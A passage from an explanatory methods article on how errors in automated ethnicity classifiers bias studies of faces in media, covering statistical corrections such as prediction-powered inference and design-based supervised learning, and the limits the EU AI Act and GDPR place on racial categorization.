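The audit's smaller shifts are less certain. The share of "Others", which combines Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, changed by −9.9 to +4.7 points depending on the emotion. If FairFace's errors on these faces vary with the emotion, they could explain part of these shifts. Wei and colleagues do not interpret the changes because the group is so diverse.

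Some differences in studies of photographs are also too large for any plausible error rate to explain. AlDahoul and colleagues report that 86% of the covers of *Vogue Japan* showed White models. If most of those models were actually Asian, the study's classifier would have had to label most Asian faces White.

### Do errors cancel in large samples?

A larger sample reduces random error, which comes from the chance selection of faces, but not systematic error, such as a tendency to label Indian actors White. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many faces makes it ten times smaller. Researchers sometimes argue that individual mistakes average out in a study with tens of thousands of faces, but this is true only of random error.

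In the earlier pool of actors, the true Indian share is 5%, but the classifier labels 3.5% of the pool Indian on average.

| Faces in the study | Measured Indian share, with 95% interval | Does the interval include the true 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9% to 5.1% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3.1% to 3.9% | No |
| 100,000 | 3.4% to 3.6% | No |

When a classifier makes errors, a small study can produce an interval wide enough to include the true value, while a larger study produces a narrower one that excludes it. Teo and colleagues used a 97% accurate classifier on 30 batches of 400 pictures and got an interval of 60.2% to 61.8%, below the true share of 64.2%. Errors also affect measured gaps between groups. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues prove that a group's measured success rate settles on the wrong value as the number of people grows.

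Published confidence intervals often make results look more reliable than they are, because they don't measure whether the labels are right. Wei and colleagues report that nearly all of their intervals are narrower than 0.03 and conclude that 1,000 pictures per condition are enough. Such intervals show only how much the result would vary if the researchers drew new pictures and labelled them with the same classifier.

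Errors in group labels lack the symmetry that lets errors in measurements like height cancel out. A height reading can be too high or too low by the same amount, but a White person can only be mislabelled as something else. Even if a classifier mislabelled 5% of every group at random, a group that makes up 90% of the faces would lose far more people than it gained. Xin and colleagues point out that mislabelling changes the quantity that the analysis estimates, as well as adding noise.

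Classification errors cancel out in a group's measured share when the number of members missed equals the number of outsiders wrongly included. For a classifier that recognizes 90% of a group and wrongly adds 3% of everyone else, this happens only when the group makes up about 23% of the faces. The classifier overstates the group's share below that level and understates it above. If the group grew from 5% to 40% of the faces, a study using this classifier would measure a rise from 7.4% to 37.8%.

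## How can a study limit or avoid these errors?

Classifying more faces narrows the confidence interval around an estimate but does not remove its bias, so a study needs some information that does not come from the classifier. The safest designs do not use a classifier at all.

### Records, identities and small samples

If the faces belong to real people, somebody may already have recorded their ethnicity, as with the Brazilian politicians in *UFPR-PEs*. A researcher who studies a studio's hiring can ask the actors themselves. The main problem with existing records is usually that they are incomplete. If a database gives the ethnicity of 90% of leading actors but only 40% of minor ones, and minor actors are less often White, the database will overstate the White share of actors even if every entry is correct.

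Knowing who is pictured helps even when there is no record of their ethnicity. Kagan and colleagues matched poster faces to actors and ran FairFace on the actors' portraits. People could instead label at least the most frequent actors by hand, and each label would cover every poster on which that actor appears. At five seconds a portrait, three people each labeling the same 2,000 actors would need about eight hours in total.

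Many studies can also skip the classifier and have people label a random sample of the pictures. If a group makes up 10% of a collection, its share of a sample of 1,000 faces will usually be within 1.9 percentage points of that. Three people can label that sample in about four hours of combined work. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) call this gold-standard-only estimation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. A gold-standard label is one the researcher treats as true. The method gives unbiased estimates with valid but wide confidence intervals. With 1,000 faces, a study of seven groups over six decades would have only about 24 faces for each of its 42 combinations of group and decade, which is too few to measure a trend. A classifier becomes worth using in studies like that.

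### Measuring skin tone instead

A study can also ask a narrower question, such as how often people with dark skin appear in adverts. This avoids assigning anyone to an ethnic group. However, automatic skin tone measures change from photograph to photograph, and a study must say how it dealt with that. Howard and colleagues conclude that photographs taken under uncontrolled conditions are unsuitable for measuring skin tone. They recommend controlled equipment, which a study of existing films or adverts cannot use.

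The Fitzpatrick scale, which many computer science studies use, does not solve the problem. It sorts people by how their skin reacts to the sun. The original 1975 version had four types and was used to set doses of ultraviolet treatment for people with white skin. A 1988 update added two types for darker skin. The standard method is to ask people how their skin reacts to sunlight, but several computer science studies had someone judge the type from a photograph. Howard and colleagues asked volunteers the standard questions and compared the answers with color meter readings. Measured lightness changed little from one type to the next, and the types correlated more with self-reported race than with measured skin tone.

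Noisy skin tone measurements can also make race look important when it is not. Howard and colleagues simulated a face recognition system whose performance depended only on skin lightness. When they added noise to the lightness estimates, their statistical analysis could identify race as the cause, because race still carried information about true lightness that the noisy estimates had lost.

A study that measures skin tone also cannot count the Latino or Asian people in its images, because skin tone does not distinguish those groups from others.

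### Hand-labelling a random sample

Researchers who do need a classifier should measure its errors on their own images. Lecture slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research list a validation sample drawn from the researcher's own sample as one requirement for correcting machine-made measurements. A benchmark is not a substitute, because error rates change with the style, age and source of the pictures.

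The number of hand-labelled faces from a group determines how precisely a study knows the classifier's recall for that group:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of faces from the group)

If a classifier's recall for a group is 90%, a sample of 200 faces from that group gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points in either direction. But if the group makes up 5% of the images, people must label about 4,000 randomly chosen faces to find 200 of its members.

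Uneven sampling finds more of the useful faces for the same effort. Suppose a collection of 100,000 faces includes 5,000 Indian faces, and the classifier recognizes 3,500 of them, classifies the other 1,500 as White and makes no other mistakes. The researchers could label 10% of the faces that the classifier called Indian and 1% of the other 96,500. They would then count each face in the 10% sample ten times and each face in the 1% sample a hundred times.

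Checking only the faces that the classifier called Indian would save the most work, but it would hide every Indian actor the classifier missed. Even the 1% sample contains only about 15 of these actors, so recall could be anywhere between about 61% and 82%. FairFace outputs a score for every group, so the researchers could sample more heavily among faces for which "Indian" had the second-highest score.

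Labellers should not see the classifier's answer, although Yamani and Baslyman's reviewer did. They also need an "unsure" option, and if the study concerns a particular audience, they should belong to that audience.

### Working back from the error rates

Once researchers know the error rates, they can correct the measured share of each group. In the pool of actors used earlier, FairFace's four-group model recognized 70% of Indian actors and gave nobody else that label. Dividing the measured Indian share of 3.5% by 0.70 gives the true share, 5%. Dividing the measured Black share of 9% by the recall for Black actors, 0.90, gives 10%. The measured White share was 82.5%, but 1 point came from Black actors and 1.5 points from Indian actors, so the true share was 80%.

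If the classifier also gives the label to outsiders, the correction has to remove them. For one group against everyone else, the formula is:

true share = (measured share − rate of false assignment) ÷ (recall − rate of false assignment)

If a classifier correctly identifies 90% of a group's members and wrongly assigns 3% of everyone else to that group, a measured share of 7.35% is corrected to (7.35 − 3) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or 5%. With more groups, the researcher solves one such equation per group simultaneously. In matrix form, the measured shares equal the confusion matrix, with its rows and columns swapped, times the true shares. Multiplying the measured shares by the inverse of the swapped matrix therefore recovers the true shares.

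Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues apply the same idea to fairness audits. In the previous section's example, group A had 900 people and group B had 100, with true success rates of 95% and 80%. The classifier mislabelled 3% of A and 10% of B, which shrank the measured gap to 11.4 points. On average, about 837 successful people receive the label A and 98 the label B. Solving the two equations that relate these counts to the true ones through the error rates gives 855 successes in A and 80 in B. Dividing by the group sizes then recovers the true rates of 95% and 80%. The correction rests on the same assumption as the bias formula, so it does not help when dim light makes both the classifier and the audited program fail.

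The correction fails when the error rates were measured on images unlike those being studied. Suppose the classifier's recall for Indian actors is 70% on studio portraits but 50% on the film stills in the study. A true share of 5% then appears as 2.5%, and dividing by 0.70 raises it only to 3.6%. This is still more than a quarter too low, though it looks more careful than the raw figure. For the same reason, a study covering several decades needs separate error rates for each period.

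Correction also adds variance. Dividing by 0.87 makes an interval about 15% wider. If a classifier gives a group's label to 50% of its members and 10% of everyone else, the divisor is 0.4 and the interval becomes two and a half times as wide. If it gives the label to 40% of the group and 30% of everyone else, the divisor is 0.1, and a sampling error of 1 point becomes 10 points. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues prove more generally that a confusion matrix that barely separates some groups greatly inflates the variance. The problem is worst for schemes with overlapping groups, such as Latino and Middle Eastern. The corrected share can also be negative. With 3% false assignment, a measured share of 2% gives about −1%.

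The error rates are also uncertain. A recall estimated at 70% from 200 faces could be anywhere from about 64% to 76%, so a measured 3.5% could be corrected to anything from 4.6% to 5.5%.

### Adding back the average gap

A newer family of methods corrects the total without estimating a confusion matrix. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the classifier's figure for the whole collection and add the average gap between hand labels and predictions in a random sample:

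corrected share = classifier's share in the whole collection + (hand-labelled share in the sample − classifier's share in the sample)

They trace the estimator to survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator.

Suppose a classifier labels 3.5% of 100,000 faces as Indian. People then label a random sample of 1,000 of them and find 52 Indian faces. The classifier labeled only 36 of those 52 as Indian, and no other faces in the sample. The gap is 16 faces in 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points, so the corrected share is 3.5% + 1.6% = 5.1%.

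The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the gaps ÷ size of the sample + variance of the predictions ÷ size of the collection)

The estimate here is 5.1% ± 0.8 points. The 1,000 hand labels alone would give 5.2% ± 1.4 points, and people would have to label about 3,000 faces to match the narrower interval. The size of the collection hardly affects the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hand-labeled sample.

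The interval's width depends on the total number of disagreements, not the net gap. If the classifier had missed 20 Indian faces and wrongly added 4, the gap would still be 16, but the interval would widen to ± 1.0 points.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, set out three assumptions behind the method, and each has a practical meaning for face images:

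- The hand-labelled images must represent the rest. If a researcher picks out the clearest faces for labelling, the classifier will look too accurate and the correction will be too small.
- The classifier must not have learned from the hand-labelled sample. Song and colleagues call this mistake double-dipping, and in their housing price data it produced intervals that were too narrow. A team that retrains FairFace on its own labelled faces needs fresh ones for the correction.
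- Every unit must have the information that the model needs to make a prediction. A face that the detector missed has none, so a sample of detected faces cannot reveal what the detector missed.

Researchers can correct for faces the software misses by having people count the faces on a random sample of whole pages or posters. Suppose the software finds an average of 1.80 faces per page in a set of picture books, of which 0.30, or 17%, are Black. People then check 500 random pages and find an average of 0.50 more faces and 0.12 more Black faces per page than the software did. Adding these differences gives 2.30 faces and 0.42 Black faces per page, a share of 18%.

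The method is not always more precise than hand labels alone. The retrained PaliGemma, for example, recognized 58% of Latino faces in its FairFace test and wrongly labeled 5.9% of the other faces Latino. In a collection that is 2% Latino, it would misclassify nearly 7 in every 100 faces as Latino or not Latino. With 1,000 hand labels, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions, from none to full. In the Latino example, the best weight is about 0.16 and the margin falls to about 0.8, barely better than with hand labels alone.

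A small pilot sample can show this in advance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of hand labels a study needs, based on the size of its collection and the quality of its predictions. When the predictions carry no information, the formulas become the classical ones for hand labels alone. Researchers who treat predictions as hand labels overestimate their study's power and plan for too few labels.

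### Correcting regressions

Many studies go beyond shares. They ask, for example, whether non-White actors are less likely to appear on the posters of expensive films once genre and year are taken into account. Egami, Hinck and colleagues designed their method, design-based supervised learning, for such regressions. It gives every face a pseudo-label:

pseudo-label = prediction + (hand label − prediction) ÷ probability of hand-labelling that face

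If nobody labelled a face by hand, its pseudo-label is the classifier's prediction. In the example with 100,000 faces, people labelled one face in a hundred, so an Indian face in the sample that the classifier missed gets a pseudo-label of 0 + (1 − 0) ÷ 0.01, or 100. The 16 missed faces in the sample contribute 1,600 and the classifier's Indian labels contribute 3,500, for a total of 5,100 out of 100,000, or 5.1% again. A pseudo-label of 100 is meaningless for a single face, and the method cannot identify which faces the classifier got wrong. It corrects only averages and the regressions built on them.

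The main requirement is that every face has a known, nonzero probability of selection. Researchers can therefore sample rare or doubtful faces more heavily, as long as they record the sampling rates.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues train another model on the hand labels and use its predictions instead of the classifier's raw labels. This model could learn, for example, that FairFace misses more Indian actors in older photographs. They divide the data into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four, so no face influences its own prediction. The estimate stays unbiased in large samples even if the model is bad, but a better model gives a narrower interval.

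They tested the method by estimating the share of texts in each category from a language model's labels, using 100 hand labels out of roughly 500 texts for each task. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points for four of the tasks.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model's labels, uncorrected | Hand labels only | Design-based supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
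| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The uncorrected labels did best on emotion because the model's mistakes there happened to nearly cancel, which nobody could have known without hand labels. Even so, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time for emotion, and 0.6% of the time for misinformation. The corrected intervals contained it in 94% to 96% of cases on all four tasks. Correction added little precision when the model was poor, as the last two rows show.

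In a separate regression simulation, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) likewise warn in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that even highly accurate classifiers of text, images and video can give misleading regression results.

In *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025) extended design-based supervised learning to images. They used it to study which visual features predict how violent a protest image looks, the images the Black Lives Matter movement shared on Twitter, and US news coverage of immigrant caravans. They conclude that ignoring even the small errors of highly accurate systems can cause substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals. The same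 calculation applies to ethnicity labels because it needs only predictions, hand labels and known sampling rates.

Design-based supervised learning needs the whole collection at the start, because people label a sample drawn from it. A study that labels a sample of one year's adverts and applies the same correction to new ones assumes that the classifier's errors stay the same. To avoid that assumption, it needs a new labelled sample each year.

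### When the hand labels are doubtful

All these corrections move the estimate toward the hand labels, including the mistakes in them. With seven groups, two careful annotators often disagree, so the corrected result depends on who labels the images.

A study can have a more trusted judge review part of the sample. Chew and Williams (2026) describe one such method in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. The classifier labels every case, two ordinary coders label a random sample, and an adjudicator rules on some of the sampled cases. The method uses the adjudicator's rulings to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier's. In their experiments, it was 10% to 17% more precise than using the adjudicated cases alone, provided the coders' labels were informative.

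The adjudicator has to see some cases on which the coders agree. Otherwise, mistakes the coders share stay in the data, as they could in FairFace's labels. Chew and Williams also define the target as whatever the adjudication procedure would decide, not as an objective truth. A study of audience perception could use a panel drawn from that audience as the adjudicator.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, use no hand labels. They combine at least three imperfect classifiers and estimate the error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. A majority vote would not be enough, since it can reduce the number of mistakes without removing the bias. Their method assumes that the classifiers err independently of one another once the analysis accounts for the true label and measured features of each item.

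That assumption is hard to defend for the usual ethnicity classifiers. FairFace, DeepFace and the retrained PaliGemma all learned from labels by FairFace's annotators, so they may all mislabel the same people. Adjusting for measured features such as brightness can handle errors that dim light causes in all three, but not errors learned from those labels. Egami and Shin advise choosing models from different families and offer a statistical test of the assumption for studies with more than three classifiers. They present their method as a complement to hand labelling, for cases where good hand labels are too costly or difficult to obtain.

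### Why dropping uncertain faces can bias the count

A simpler remedy is to keep only the faces on which the classifier is confident. This makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it can make the group shares worse. Take 800 White and 200 Latino faces and a cut-off that keeps 90% of the White faces and 50% of the Latino ones:

| | All faces | Faces above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| White faces | 800 | 720 |
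| Latino faces | 200 | 100 |
| Faces labelled Latino | 180 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Measured Latino share | 18.0% | 12.2% |

In this example, the classifier makes no mistakes above the cut-off, yet the measured share is further from the true 20% than it is without one. Without the cut-off, the classifier mislabels 60 Latino faces as White and 40 White faces as Latino, so most of the errors cancel out. The cut-off removes a larger proportion of the Latino faces than of the White ones. Such uneven losses are likely in practice because classifiers give lower confidence scores to some groups than others.

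Hand-labelling a sample of the 820 remaining faces would not expose the problem, because every label would be correct. Song and colleagues found the same weakness in their housing data. When the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, every method gave biased estimates, including an analysis of only the observed values.

It is better to send a low-scoring face to a person than to drop it. Here people would label all 180 doubtful faces and a random 10% of the other 820, about 262 in total. Some high-scoring faces still need checking because unfamiliar pictures can also get high scores. Design-based supervised learning can combine the two groups because the researchers know both sampling rates. A study that can't collect hand labels can at least report the range for the Latino share, which would run from 10% if none of the 180 dropped faces were Latino to 28% if all of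 them were.

### What European law allows

In the European Union, a study must also check whether it may classify people by race. *Article 5* (2024) of the AI Act prohibits using systems that individually categorise people from their biometric data to infer their race. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the limits of the ban with the help of the European Commission's guidelines. Five conditions must all hold: someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system; the system does biometric categorization; it categorizes individual people; it does so from their biometric data; and it infers one of the listed characteristics. Several uses fall outside:

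- Labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired set of biometric data, for instance to check that the training data for another AI system represents all groups. *Recital 30* of the Act also excludes lawful labelling of this kind.
- Estimating characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity for a group as a whole, without singling out individuals.
- Sorting people by physical traits such as skin or eye color without inferring their race.
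- Categorization that is a technically necessary part of another commercial service, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face.

A study that reports only the percentage of faces in each group across thousands of adverts resembles the group-level case. Matching posters to named actors and then classifying each actor's portrait is more accurate, but it attaches a race to an identifiable person, so it comes closer to what the Act bans. The exception for labelling datasets might cover this method, but the Future of Privacy Forum's examples concern training data, medical images and police work, so whether it extends to media research is uncertain. The Act separately exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research, but this exemption may not cover a general tool that a researcher downloads. Computer-generated faces raise fewer questions,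 because the ban concerns natural persons.

Systems that infer protected characteristics from biometric data but fall outside the ban count as high-risk and face further obligations. These were due to start in August 2026, but on May 29, 2026, the EU Council and Parliament adopted an amendment that postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this type of system, partly because technical standards were late.

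The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies. It generally forbids processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unsettled how the two laws fit together, since the GDPR may permit some processing that the AI Act prohibits. So consent from the people in the photographs may not be enough.
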